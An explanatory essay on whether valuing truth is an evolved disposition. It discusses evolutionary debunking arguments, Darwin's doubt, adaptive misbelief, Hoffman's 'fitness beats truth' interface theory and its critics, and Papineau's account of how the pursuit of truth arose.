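# Is Valuing Truth an Evolved Disposition, and Can We Still Trust Our Beliefs About Truth?

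## What does it mean to value truth, and when is such a trait an adaptation?

Valuing truth means being disposed to want and seek true beliefs, and to hold oneself and others to getting things right. Since humans evolved, evolution might explain why they have this disposition. A further, philosophical question is whether people have any reason to doubt that truth is valuable, or to distrust human ways of finding it, if they care about truth only because doing so helped their ancestors leave descendants. Epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and the philosophy of biology both address these questions.

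People want to know many things that are of no use to them. Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *When knowledge hurts*, measured how much pain forty volunteers would accept to learn something useless. In each round, the volunteers watched an animated coin toss. The coin's red and blue sides carried different sums of points, but the volunteers did not know which colour carried which sum. They could find out by accepting a painful pulse of heat on the forearm. If they refused, the coin still fell and they still collected their winnings, but they did not learn how much they had won. The volunteers knew that the information could not change anything. Even at the highest level of pain, which averaged about 46°C, they chose to find out nearly half the time.

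These choices are not enough to show that the volunteers valued truth. The more anxious volunteers chose the information more often when it involved little pain, which suggests that some of them accepted the pain to end the suspense. Bode and colleagues also cite experiments in which monkeys, starlings and pigeons preferred advance information that they could not use, and few people would say that pigeons value truth. It is easy to confuse having true beliefs, wanting them, believing that truth is valuable, and holding beliefs about truth itself.

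Even a simple creature can have true beliefs. The philosopher Frank Ramsey described a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Tim Crane, in *Human uniqueness and the pursuit of knowledge*, grants that the chicken has a simple belief that can be correct or incorrect. But if the chicken eats such a caterpillar one day and feels fine, it behaves differently from then on but does not discover that it was wrong.

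Wanting true beliefs requires a concept of error because, as Crane argues, nobody can set out to avoid error without one. But the concept is not enough. David Papineau points out in *The Evolution of Knowledge* that a creature able to think about truth need not want it.

Believing that truth is valuable is a judgement about worth, and a person can make that judgement without wanting to know the truth, or the reverse. Papineau imagines a man who spends a month counting the blades of grass in his garden. Onlookers will think he has wasted the month, though they will not deny that he knows how many blades there are. The man might even agree that he is wasting his time and go on counting. Someone else can sincerely believe that it is better to know and still leave a letter from the hospital unopened.

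Beliefs about truth also differ from valuing truth. Examples are the beliefs that most of one's everyday beliefs are true and that a valid argument never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Neither implies that truth is worth having, so a person could accept both without caring about truth.

An evolutionary account of one of these four does not carry over to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* makes a related point about the evolutionary study of knowledge. It distinguishes two programmes, one on how brains and senses evolved and one on how theories and standards of knowledge develop, and says that success in either does not justify the other.

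The claim that truth is valuable can mean that it is instrumentally valuable, as a means to something else, or intrinsically valuable, for its own sake. In Crane's example, a navigator wants to know where the stars are in order to get home, while an amateur star-gazer plots their positions over the year because he wants to know how things are up there. A sceptic might say that the star-gazer's knowledge is instrumental too, since it satisfies his desire to know. Crane replies that all knowledge is instrumental in this thin sense, but that people who want knowledge of a subject for some further purpose still differ from people who only want to know about it.

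Even the star-gazer does not want truths merely because they are true, a point Crane takes from the philosopher Jane Heal. If someone asks why he wants to know the distance to Orion, "because it would be a true belief" is no answer, since a belief about the number of blades of grass could be true too. He has to say something about the stars. He counts as valuing truth because he holds himself to getting it right on the subject he cares about. His case shows that people value some truths intrinsically, but this psychological claim does not settle whether those truths have intrinsic value.

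### The taste for sugar

An evolutionary explanation of truth-valuing could take several forms, and the liking for sweetness helps show how they differ. Most newborn mammals, including humans, respond to sweetness with pleased faces and sucking, according to the 2025 twin study *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*. The usual explanation is that sweetness signalled energy and drew infants to breast milk, so ancestors who liked it did better. If so, the liking is an adaptation, a trait that exists because its effects helped ancestors survive and reproduce. Lewens, in *Adaptation*, quotes a stricter definition from the philosopher Elliott Sober, on which trait A is an adaptation for task T in a population if and only if A became prevalent there because there was selection for A, and A's advantage came from helping to perform T.

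On this definition, whether a trait is an adaptation depends on its history. A liking for sugar is still an adaptation, even though sugar is now cheap and the liking rots teeth and adds to obesity. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) observe in *Sex and Death* that literacy is highly advantageous in most modern societies but is probably a side effect of much older abilities, which have not changed in the few thousand years since writing spread. So the usefulness of truth-seeking today, in medicine or engineering, does not show that natural selection favoured it. Some biologists prefer definitions that leave history out. Lewens discusses one from Reeve and Sherman, on which an adaptation is whichever variant of a trait has the highest fitness among a specified set in a given environment. The historical definition is the right one for truth-valuing, because the philosophical worry is about what caused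 people to value truth.

A by-product is a trait that selection did not favour for its own effects, but that exists because it comes with other traits that were selected. The liking for artificial sweeteners is a fair example. They supply almost no energy, but people enjoy them because they activate the taste system that responds to sugar. Papineau calls such traits "spandrels", a term from biology.

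Other tastes are learned. The 2023 review *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* distinguishes the innate preference for sweetness from the "sweet tooth" that comes with exposure to sweet food, though there is little evidence on how much experience changes the innate liking. Eating cake at birthdays is more clearly a culturally learned custom, since children pick it up from the people around them. It still builds on the innate liking for sweetness, and valuing truth might similarly combine an evolved curiosity with what people learn from schools, courts and laboratories.

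A child who reaches for honey wants the honey and isn't thinking about energy or descendants. Honey is a proximate goal for the child, meaning something an organism wants for its own sake because wanting it led to reproductive success in the past. Papineau's examples are food, warmth and sex. Our ancestors could not reliably have worked out how these things affected their reproductive success, and those who simply wanted them did well anyway. An adaptation can therefore consist in wanting something for its own sake. Crane similarly distinguishes the evolutionary reason why a capacity for knowledge exists from a person's reason for using it. If truth is a proximate goal, the star-gazer wants to know about the stars for the sake of knowing, just as he thinks he does.

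Biologists can check the sugar story against other species. Cats, which live on meat, carry a broken copy of a gene that the sweet receptor needs. Valuing truth is harder to check, because no other species is known to argue about whether someone got something right, and brains leave few fossils.

### Debunking arguments

Whichever explanation is correct, some people will feel that it discredits what it explains. A debunking argument tries to turn that feeling into reasoning. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form in two premises and a conclusion, where S is a person, p a proposition and X a cause:

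- *Causal premise.* X explains S's belief that p.
- *Epistemic premise.* X does not track the truth about p.
- *Conclusion.* S's belief that p is unjustified.

A process tracks the truth when the beliefs it produces depend on what is true, so that different facts would tend to produce different beliefs. Kahane's simplest example of a process that does not track the truth is flipping a coin to decide whether to believe something. Another is a doting mother's admiration for whatever her son does, since she would admire him just as much if he had done the opposite.

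The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane remarks that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but this is no reason to doubt the theory. A cause debunks a belief only if it leaves no room for other causes that do track the truth. Kahane also considers the suggestion that Karl Marx owed his views on alienation to a painful skin disease. Even if he did, he might later have looked for good reasons, found them, and kept his views because of them. Likewise, showing that evolution started people off valuing truth is not enough to debunk that value if later reflection gave them independent grounds for it.

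Kahane thinks it makes no difference to the debunker whether the trait is an adaptation or a by-product, at least for beliefs about value, because a by-product, or a trait that spread by chance, has even less connection with the truth about values than an adaptation has. Showing that truth-valuing is one of these would therefore not protect it from debunking. For perception, Kahane accepts the common assumption that eyes and ears were useful to our ancestors because they were accurate about the surroundings. If so, an evolutionary cause can be a truth-tracking one. An evolutionary cause therefore doesn't by itself show whether a belief is trustworthy, and the epistemic premise needs a separate defence for each kind of belief.

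Debunking arguments also establish less than people often suppose. *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context* (Wollen, 2021) gives the example of a man who reads half past twelve from a clock and then learns from a trustworthy friend that the clock stopped months ago. He should give up his belief about the time, though for all he knows it may be half past twelve. If he had looked outside and seen the sun setting, he would have had evidence that his belief was false. His friend instead gave him evidence that its support was bad, which philosophers call an undermining or undercutting defeater. Debunking arguments supply only defeaters of this sort. As Kahane says, they do not show that a belief is false or justify believing the opposite, and they may apply to both sides of a dispute at once.

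A successful debunking of the value of truth would thus remove a reason for thinking truth valuable, without showing that it is worthless. That can still be serious, because some beliefs have little other support. The star-gazer, if asked why it is good to be right about the stars apart from any use, will soon be able to say only that it seems so to him. Kahane expects debunking to do the most damage to beliefs like this, which rest on intuition alone.

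Substituting different beliefs for p raises three separate doubts. The first is that people may value truth for its own sake only because true beliefs were useful to their ancestors or because, as Nietzsche suspected, living together required it. The second is about standards of evidence, such as the principle that a regularity observed many times gives a reason to expect it again. Perhaps these standards feel compelling because following them was useful, and would feel so whether or not they were correct. The third is about whether memory, perception and reasoning are reliable, meaning that they tend to produce mostly true beliefs in a given range of circumstances.

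A person can have one of these doubts without the other. In an experiment that Papineau describes, people read about Linda, who studied sociology and reads the *Guardian*, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. Most choose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is a reason to doubt people's reasoning, but not the standard by which it is judged. Someone could also decide that truth has no intrinsic value and still trust their eyesight and arithmetic.

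The doubts also rest on different assumptions. Kahane points out that it makes sense to say evolution failed to lead us to the truth about values only if there is such a truth, independent of what anyone wants or thinks. Philosophers call this view realism. The doubt about reliability does not require realism about values, because whether memories are mostly accurate is an ordinary question of fact.

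### From Aristotle to Darwin

The idea that valuing truth is part of human nature is far older than the theory of evolution. Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, from the fourth century BC, begins "All men by nature desire to know." His evidence is the pleasure people take in their senses, above all sight, even when they don't intend to do anything. On the reading that Crane adopts from the philosopher Jonathan Lear, Aristotle meant a desire to know for its own sake. Aristotle is claiming that people want knowledge, not that the beliefs they naturally form are true.

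In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid connected nature with truth. Kahane reports Reid's view that people should have more confidence in a belief if they formed it naturally, before they could reason or receive instruction. This is sensible enough if a benevolent and all-knowing God gave humans their natural inclinations. Without that assumption, the inference needs other support. Darwin expressed the resulting worry most memorably.

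Darwin wrote *To William Graham* (3 July 1881) while reading *The Creed of Science* by Graham, a philosopher and political economist. He agrees with Graham that the universe is not the result of chance, but then confesses to a "horrid doubt" whether the convictions of a mind that developed from the minds of lower animals are "at all trustworthy". He asks whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind.

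The philosopher Alvin Plantinga has quoted these lines to support his argument that evolution without God would give people reason to doubt nearly all their beliefs. Wollen shows that Darwin meant much less. The letter concerns a grand conviction about the origin of the universe, and Darwin's autobiography raises the same doubt about the mind's "grand conclusions" concerning God. In August 1881 he told the civil servant Thomas Farrer that he could put little or no faith in human intuitions, because he could not doubt that the human mind had developed from a mind like an animal's. He could hardly have been so sure of this if he thought evolution discredited every belief. Darwin's doubt covered intuitions without evidence behind them and abstruse questions of metaphysics and theology.

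Graham was unimpressed even by the limited version. In his reply, *From William Graham*, he allowed that there were all sorts of arguments against human intuitions, but he could not see how evolution strengthened them. Reasoning also developed from animal minds, and nobody distrusts it for that reason. "Why is the case different with the faculty which gives data?" he asked. A reader could respond by trusting intuition more or by trusting reasoning less. To keep his doubt limited, Darwin needed selection to have acted differently on the two. It may have, since our ancestors could die from being wrong about where a leopard was, but not from being wrong about the origin of the universe.

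## Does natural selection favour true beliefs?

The optimistic answer starts from cases like the leopard. A creature that is wrong about where to find predators, water and edible plants will probably leave fewer descendants than one that is right. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine remarked that creatures who persistently draw the wrong lessons from experience have a "pathetic but praiseworthy" tendency to die before reproducing. He was explaining why people's inborn sense of similarity works well enough for them to learn from experience. His claim is about having true beliefs, and selection could have produced those without producing a desire for truth.

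McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), describe the prevailing view as an optimistic one, on which beliefs are tools for acting and evolution designed the system that produces them to aim at truth. They find this view in the work of the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan and in Dennett's own earlier writing. The system has to respond to evidence, because McKay and Dennett think one that produced mostly true beliefs without evidence would be an oracle, as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Boudry and Vlerick also defend the optimistic view in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, where they hold that true beliefs are better guides to the world than false ones.

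The philosopher Richard Feldman sets out the argument in order to criticise it. On this argument, true beliefs help a creature survive more than false ones do, so reliable ways of forming beliefs help more than unreliable ones. Reliable ways are rational ways, and humans have evolved, so humans must be rational. Feldman objects that a way of thinking can be advantageous without anyone having it. Eyes in the back of the head would have been useful, but selection can only spread variants that arise. He also agrees with the philosopher Stephen Stich, the best-known critic of the optimists, that selection does not have to favour reliable ways of forming beliefs.

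### When errors are cheap

Stich considers an animal that eats many kinds of food and has to judge which ones are poisonous. If it wrongly rejects a wholesome berry, it can eat something else, but if it wrongly accepts a poisonous one, it may die. An animal that avoided every food it had eaten shortly before falling ill would do well, even if most of those foods were harmless. A rival with a more reliable method that occasionally let some poison through could leave fewer descendants. Fitness, the number of descendants an animal can expect to leave, depends on how harmful its mistakes are as well as how many it makes.

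Stich also pointed to experiments in which people reason badly. In one, people see four cards and must choose which to turn over to test whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose wrongly, but people do far better when the cards become envelopes and the rule is that a sealed envelope has a fivepenny stamp on it. Feldman complains that Stich relied on unsubstantiated interpretations of such results, and the envelope version does suggest that people have the skill but use it unevenly. In any case, such experiments can show that people make mistakes, but not that selection favoured those mistakes, so the argument has to rest on the costs.

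Suppose that snakes cause two in every hundred rustles in the grass. Running away reduces fitness by 1 unit, whether or not there is a snake, and staying put beside a snake reduces it by 100. Someone who always runs loses 100 units per hundred rustles. Someone who always stays, because there is probably no snake, is right 98 times but loses 200 units.

A person who can partly tell snakes from wind may still do worse than one who always runs. Compared with always running, acting on a detector saves 1 unit for each harmless rustle it ignores and loses 99 units for each snake it misses. With 98 harmless rustles and two snakes, the detector is worth following only if the share of harmless rustles it ignores is more than about 2.02 times the share of snakes it misses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form of this condition. A detector that ignores 90 per cent of harmless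 rustles but misses half the snakes is right about 89 times in a hundred, yet a person who follows it loses about 111 units, compared with 100 for always running. If it misses only one snake in ten, the loss falls to about 32.

So selection can favour accuracy, but of a particular kind. The philosopher Bence Nanay discusses this "better safe than sorry" argument using Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between Cartesian reliability, which means avoiding false beliefs, and Jamesian reliability, named after William James, which means not missing truths. A person who took every rustle for a snake would never miss a snake but would be wrong 98 times in a hundred. If a miss does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, selection will favour avoiding misses even if that means many false alarms.

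### One belief, many decisions

But the person who always runs need not believe that there is a snake. People buy fire insurance without believing that their houses will burn down. Someone who thinks "it is probably the wind, but I am not staying to find out" has an accurate belief and a cautious policy. As long as running is the only thing at stake, selection cannot distinguish this person from one who believes that every rustle is a snake, because both run every time and lose 100.

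The difference appears when the same belief affects a second decision. Suppose people eat snakes, and anyone who has run to safety can come back with a long spear and search the grass. Searching uses 1 unit and yields 20 if the snake is there. The person who believes that every rustle is a snake searches every time, uses 100 units, finds two snakes worth 40 in all, and so loses another 60.

| What the person believes about a rustle | Running away | Searching | Total loss per 100 rustles |
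|---|---|---|---|
| It is a snake | Runs, loses 100 | Searches, loses 60 | 160 |
| It is not a snake | Stays, loses 200 | Does not search | 200 |
| There is a 2 per cent chance of a snake | Runs, loses 100 | Does not search | 100 |

Running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 per cent, and searching only when it is above 5 per cent. The true chance lies between the two, so an accurate estimate gets both decisions right, while a flat belief that there is or is not a snake gets one of them wrong. The philosopher Christopher Stephens, building on work by Elliott Sober, argued on these lines that true beliefs tend to be advantageous when one belief affects several decisions, even if a false one would be harmless or useful in some of them.

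This argument does not guarantee accuracy. A person who believed in the snakes but hated searching for them would also lose only 100, because the odd desire would cancel out the false belief. Such combinations are important to Plantinga's argument against trusting evolved minds. But they become harder to maintain as the person makes more decisions, because each new use of the belief, such as deciding where to camp or what to tell the children, needs another compensating oddity, while a true belief works with ordinary desires every time. The pressure towards accuracy is weaker if all the decisions call for the same behaviour, or if working out the true chance takes time the person doesn't have.

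Nanay takes a similar middle position. He thinks correctness is selectively advantageous only for representations that directly bring about and guide an action. A monkey reaching for a branch has to be right about where the branch is. If a belief influences behaviour only indirectly, a mistake on the safe side may do no harm.

### Could a false belief itself be an adaptation?

Cautious policies explain away many apparent cases of useful error, but perhaps not all. McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that people evolved to have. They call any belief that is wholly or partly false a misbelief, and they first divide misbeliefs by whether the system that produced them was working properly.

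Some false beliefs come from a fault in the system that forms beliefs. A few patients believe that their own reflection is a stranger who follows them around. One of them had trouble perceiving faces, and another could see faces normally but could not make sense of mirrors. These delusions are more like short sight than an adaptation. Other false beliefs come from a system that is working properly, just as a straight stick in water looks bent to someone with healthy eyes. Most of these are tolerable side effects, because no system with limited resources gets everything right. McKay and Dennett asked whether any of them exist because they are both false and useful.

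They set three demanding conditions for an adaptive misbelief. It must have been systematically useful in the evolutionary past, so a lucky falsehood does not count. It must be a belief and not merely a prudent way of acting, which rules out the person who runs from every rustle while suspecting it is only the wind. And the misbelief itself must provide the benefit, rather than being a by-product of a biased system that does good overall. They illustrate the last condition with the car mirror that makes other cars look further away than they are. Drivers benefit from the wide field of view that comes with the distortion, but not from misjudging the distance. An alarm clock that set itself ten minutes fast without its owner knowing would be a better model of an adaptive misbelief, though the owner would soon notice.

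McKay and Dennett surveyed candidates including delusions, self-deception and religion. They also considered whether some minds have an equivalent of a fuse, which is designed to break in order to protect something more valuable. Some candidates were not directly useful, others were not obviously false, and others were not really beliefs. Only positive illusions met all the conditions. These are the tendencies to rate oneself more highly than the facts warrant, to overestimate one's control over events and to expect an unrealistically good future. People hold these views sincerely, and psychologists had linked them to better health and greater persistence. The benefit seemed to come from the inflated opinion itself, because people who think they can recover or succeed will try harder.

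Later evidence supports the link between flattering self-beliefs and well-being, but does not clearly show that the benefit depends on the beliefs being false. A 2019 meta-analysis by Michael Dufner and colleagues found that people who overrate themselves tend to be more satisfied with life and less depressed, though the effect on their relations with others was less favourable. In the same year, Sarah Humberg and colleagues tested rival explanations in five studies that compared people's opinions of their own reasoning or vocabulary with their test scores. For most measures of adjustment, the best predictor was how highly people rated themselves, whether or not their scores justified it. Overrating oneself had only some specific benefits.

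If thinking well of oneself helps equally when it is true, positive illusions pass McKay and Dennett's test less clearly than they seemed to in 2009. This gives little support to the view that selection favours true beliefs, because a disposition to think well of oneself regardless of the facts does not track the truth, even if selection never favoured the errors themselves. Well-being in modern volunteers also does not show how many descendants their ancestors left. Positive illusions remain a plausible candidate for an evolved bias, but a weak one for an evolved preference for falsehood.

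Theorists have also modelled misperceptions that help a group. In *Evolving useful delusions* (2014), simulated agents act rationally on the payoffs they perceive for cooperating or cheating, but those perceptions can evolve to differ from the real payoffs. In the less competitive environments, the agents evolve to misperceive the payoffs and so cooperate. An agent that saw the payoffs accurately could exploit its neighbours and do better in the short term. The delusion therefore helps the society but keeps the individual from taking that gain, which distinguishes it from the illusions in McKay and Dennett's survey.

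### Fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues go much further, arguing that perception in general evolved to guide behaviour and not to depict the world. They compare perception to a computer desktop. A blue folder icon helps its user find a file, but nothing inside the machine is blue or shaped like a folder. On their "interface theory", perceived objects, and even space and time, may likewise be useful without resembling reality.

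One line of support comes from models in which creatures with different perceptual systems compete. Martínez reconstructs the basic case in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019). A creature chooses between resources, such as bananas, whose colours fall on a scale from 0 (green) to 1. It cannot see the exact colour, only which of four categories the colour falls into, and it picks the banana in the category it ranks highest. Hoffman's group counts its perception as accurate, or "veridical", if the categories preserve the order of the scale, so that anything in a higher category is further along it.

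If bananas become steadily more nutritious from green to black, an accurate system does best, with an average payoff of 0.74. But green bananas and black, rotten ones are both poor food, and the best lie in the middle. Many resources, such as water, are likewise best in intermediate amounts. In this case the best accurate system averages only 0.48, because it has to put rotten bananas in the same top category as ripe ones or in a higher one. A system that puts green and black bananas together in one "bad" category averages 0.67. A creature with this system can recognise a good banana but can't tell whether a bad one is unripe or rotten.

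Chetan Prakash, Kyle Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, generalise the point in a theorem. Their group includes Hoffman. Here two strategies have the same senses and differ in what they do with the signal. A signal usually leaves several states of the world possible, and both strategies use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, to work out how probable each one is. They also know how much fitness each state would yield. From there they proceed differently:

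- *Truth* settles on the single most probable state for each signal, looks up the fitness of that state, and chooses the signal with the highest figure.
- *Fitness-only* multiplies the fitness of every possible state by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the signal with the highest expected fitness.

Their numerical example has three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3 units, with prior probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. The first signal appears with probability 1/4 for the best food, 3/4 for the middling one and 1/4 for the worst. The second appears with probabilities 3/4, 1/4 and 3/4. After the first signal, the chances of the three foods are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13, and the expected fitness is 5. After the second, they are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and the expected fitness is 6.6. The Truth strategy goes by the most likely food, which is the middling one after the first signal and the worst one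 after the second, so it chooses the first. The Fitness-only strategy chooses the second because it takes account of the 1/5 chance of a food worth 20. Over generations, this difference drives Truth to extinction.

To prove the theorem, Prakash and colleagues imagine two players taking turns to choose a territory. Fitness-only's first choice never has a lower expected payoff than Truth's, because the strategy is defined as maximising expected payoff. It can fail to dominate only when both strategies favour the same territory and one player has to take its second choice. They put the chance of this at 2/(n − 1) for n possible sensory states, so Fitness-only strictly dominates with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This lower bound is one third for four sensory states, 80 per cent for eleven, and 98 per cent for a hundred and one. They conclude that trying to estimate the true state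 of the world confers no evolutionary advantage.

The theorem supports less than this. The losing strategy resembles the person in the snake example who stays put because there is probably no snake. It throws away everything it has worked out about the world except the most likely state. Fitness-only keeps the probabilities of all the states, which the theorem assumes are correct. A creature with mistaken probabilities would choose worse territories. The losing strategy acts on its best guess as though it were certain, which people who care about truth have no need to do.

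The probability in the theorem also depends on counting all possible payoff functions, including ones that vary without any pattern, and on treating it as a coincidence when both strategies prefer the same territory. But both strategies use the same probabilities and payoffs, so they will often agree, especially when the senses leave little doubt about the state of the world. Real payoffs also rarely lack a pattern. Slightly saltier water, for example, is usually only slightly better or worse. Finally, Prakash and colleagues believe that perception takes place in a space of representations that may not correspond to the world at all. Their theorem cannot establish this, because both strategies it compares draw inferences about the world itself.

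### Creatures with more than one thing to do

The banana model is harder to dismiss, because there the creature loses track of the order of things and still prospers. The model's weakness is that the creature uses what it sees for only one purpose. Martínez considers bark beetles, some of which choose trees by their smell and the colour of their bark. He supposes that a low concentration of an odour marks a good tree if the bark is dark, and a high concentration marks one if the bark is light. The beetle would then be unable to identify good trees by smell alone.

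Sorting odours by usefulness now works badly. A system tuned only to light-barked trees earns 0.40, and one that groups together the odours that are good on either kind of tree earns 0.44. A system that reports concentrations in their true order earns 0.66, about 50% more than the better of the other two, because the beetle can then prefer low concentrations on dark bark and high ones on light bark. The accurate system no longer does best if the best concentrations for the two kinds of tree differ by less than roughly one standard deviation of the payoff curve. A given odour is then about equally useful on both kinds of tree, as in Hoffman's model.

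In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea with simulated evolution. They imagine a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty pools. It can confuse pools that are too salty with pools that are not salty enough and still lay its eggs in the right place. But if it also eats fly larvae that live in fresh water, the same confusion will make it go hungry.

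In simulations by Berke and colleagues, a thousand agents chose among eleven resources, which each agent perceived as either red or green. Agents that collected more fitness left more offspring, with occasional mutations in their colour scheme. The researchers counted a scheme as veridical if it divided the scale once, with all the reds on one side and all the greens on the other. Only about 1 per cent of the random schemes at the start were veridical. Each simulation ran for 1,500 generations, and the researchers varied the number of payoff functions, or tasks, that the agents faced.

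With a single task, veridical perception came to dominate in 8 per cent of simulations, much as Hoffman's results would predict. It dominated in 12 per cent with five tasks, in most simulations with 200, and in 97 per cent with 2,000. So many tasks were needed partly because they were sampled at random, which made many of them alike. In a second set of simulations, with only two tasks, veridical perception dominated every time if the tasks were very different and in 91 per cent of runs if they were moderately different. If the tasks were nearly identical, it lost in 90 per cent of runs.

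Defenders of Hoffman's view could reply that perception might change with the task, so that an apple looks one way to a hungry person and another to someone who needs a thing to throw. Berke and colleagues answer that human vision does not seem to be that flexible. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal to a person who has just measured them. They admit that psychologists still dispute how far goals and beliefs can alter what people see, and they make their argument conditional on perception being fairly rigid. They also allow that the interface theory might suit a dung beetle, which perhaps has only one use for its ball of dung.

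Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth* (2026), gives a mathematical proof for the rigid case, in which a creature has one fixed way of sorting states of the world into percepts and must use it for all its tasks. For any two states that the creature confuses, he measures how differently the tasks treat them by averaging the squared difference between their values over the tasks. The creature loses more from the confusion when this average is larger and when the two states are more common. If the average is zero, the creature loses nothing by confusing the states. If it is positive, the creature always loses something, and selection favours telling the states apart as far as its stock of percepts allows. Hoffman's result is the special case with a single task.

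Dalla Riva calls the outcome "ecological veridicality", because the creature gains the distinctions its way of life requires, not a complete picture. His simulations also support Stich's point about errors that do little harm. In runs with as many percepts as states, about 65 per cent of a population evolved a fully accurate system when the tasks separated all the states clearly. When the tasks treated some states almost alike, hardly any did, because mutation introduced confusions faster than selection could remove them. The proof is also limited because a population can reach only the best system that its mutations can produce.

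Discarding information is not an advantage in itself, though Hoffman's work can give that impression. *When Does Less Information Pay* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) checked every possible way of sorting four equally likely states, with three yes-or-no tasks. A creature that keeps the right single distinction can solve a task perfectly, while one that keeps more information, but about the wrong thing, is correct only 75 per cent of the time. But adding distinctions to those a creature already has never lowered its best possible score. In 135 such comparisons, the finer system did better in 90 and equally well in 45, since a creature can ignore a distinction it doesn't need. Coarser perception wins such comparisons only when the extra information takes resources to get or use. It usually does in a real animal, because eyes and brains use energy, and this is a sounder reason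 than the theorem to expect evolution to leave out much of the truth.

Other replies describe further ways in which accurate perception can help an animal survive and reproduce. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, Angelucci et al. argue that partly accurate perception does better when the environment in Hoffman's model can change. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) distinguishes tasks that an animal can manage with shortcuts from tasks that need an accurate internal model of its surroundings, and puts vision among the latter. Dalla Riva takes another example from the psychologist Barton Anderson, that of an animal that needs to keep its salt level steady. If it perceived only that the level was bad, it would not know whether to look for salt or for water.

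None of these replies shows that the world is exactly as it looks. In Berke and colleagues' simulations, a perception counts as "veridical" if it divides an eleven-step scale at a single point. A creature's perceptions could preserve the order of things without otherwise resembling anything outside it, and colours may well be like that. But if a creature gets order and difference right, its perceptions depend on the facts, which is enough for them to track the truth about those facts. The results are also about perception, so they offer little reassurance about beliefs that don't affect what anyone does, such as the grand conclusions that worried Darwin.

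### Does the theory undermine itself?

Critics have also accused the interface theory of undermining its own evidence. Its models concern organisms that compete for food and territory and leave offspring, which biologists know about from observation. If perception gives no insight into the objective world, those observations are not evidence that the theory of evolution describes that world, and Hoffman's argument loses its starting premise. Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, a commentary, argues that the interface theory contradicts itself and ends in solipsism, the view that nobody can know that anything exists except their own mind.

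Hummel objected that if the interface theory of perception is true, nobody can ever know it. In Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman and his colleagues reply that the same holds for every scientific theory, since the data are always compatible with countless others. This misses the difficulty, which is that the interface theory implies that the scientists testing it see icons rather than the world as it is. The theory of relativity can't be proved either, but it doesn't imply this about the astronomers who tested it.

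A better defence treats the argument as a reduction to absurdity. Suppose that perception shows people the world as it is. Then biology is roughly right, and if biology implies that perception does not show people the world as it is, the supposition leads to a contradiction. Someone can make this argument without trusting perception. But it works only if biology has that implication, and the replies from Martínez and from Berke and colleagues give good reason to think it does not for animals that have many tasks.

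Hoffman also appeals to universal Darwinism, the idea that natural selection is an abstract process that occurs wherever things vary, compete and copy themselves. On this view, the process could be real even if animals and their genes were only icons. But this does not settle the matter in his favour, because the winner in the models depends on how many tasks a creature has, how much they differ and how many resources it takes to get information. We can learn these things about actual creatures only by observing them.

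## Did we evolve to want the truth for its own sake?

Even if natural selection favours true beliefs, the desire to have them needs a separate explanation. Papineau argues that people became able to pursue truth as a by-product of two other abilities. He then conjectures that selection added a desire for truth.

Papineau starts by asking how a species that does badly on quite simple laboratory problems managed to send a man to the moon. In one of these problems, a cancer affects 1 per cent of people like you, and a test detects every case but also comes out positive for 10 per cent of healthy people. Most people greatly overestimate the chance that you have the cancer if you test positive. Out of a thousand people, the ten with the cancer test positive, but so do 99 healthy people, so the chance is 10 in 109, or about 9 per cent.

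Papineau answers that people can notice which of their ways of thinking go wrong and deliberately adopt better ones. Someone who has learned a little probability theory calculates the answer instead of trusting a hunch. He thinks much of civilization developed in this way. Astronomers kept records to avoid mistakes about the past, and courts adopted elaborate procedures to avoid false verdicts. Most people who use long division have never thought about why it works, because schools pass on methods that a few people worked out. He also suggests that so many of the laboratory mistakes involve probability because nobody had a clear notion of it until 1654, although people have been able to pursue truth for at least 100,000 years.

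### Sally's sweets and the tiger in the tree

To adopt a method because it leads to the truth, a person needs some idea of truth and some ability to work out what leads to it. Papineau thinks that the idea of truth came with the understanding of other minds. Psychologists test this understanding by telling children a story in which Sally puts her sweets in a basket and her mother moves them to a drawer while Sally is out of the room. When asked where Sally will look for the sweets, children begin to answer "in the basket" between the ages of three and four. A child who gives this answer understands that Sally acts on her belief and that the belief is false. Such a child can also want to avoid having false beliefs.

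This wish does not require an abstract notion of truth. An ancestor who wanted to know whether there was a tiger in the tree wanted to believe it was there if it was, and not there if it was not. Papineau points out that anyone who understands Sally's mistake can want this, and that anyone who finds a good way to get it will have more true beliefs about tigers.

The tiger example also helps with an objection from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that truth cannot be a goal because nobody can see it in advance or recognise it on reaching it. Horacio Arlo Costa, in a review of Papineau's collected essays, *The Roots of Reason*, says that Papineau has to face this objection. Someone watching for tigers cannot be certain they are right, but they can discover that an earlier guess was wrong, and this is enough to make some ways of looking better than others.

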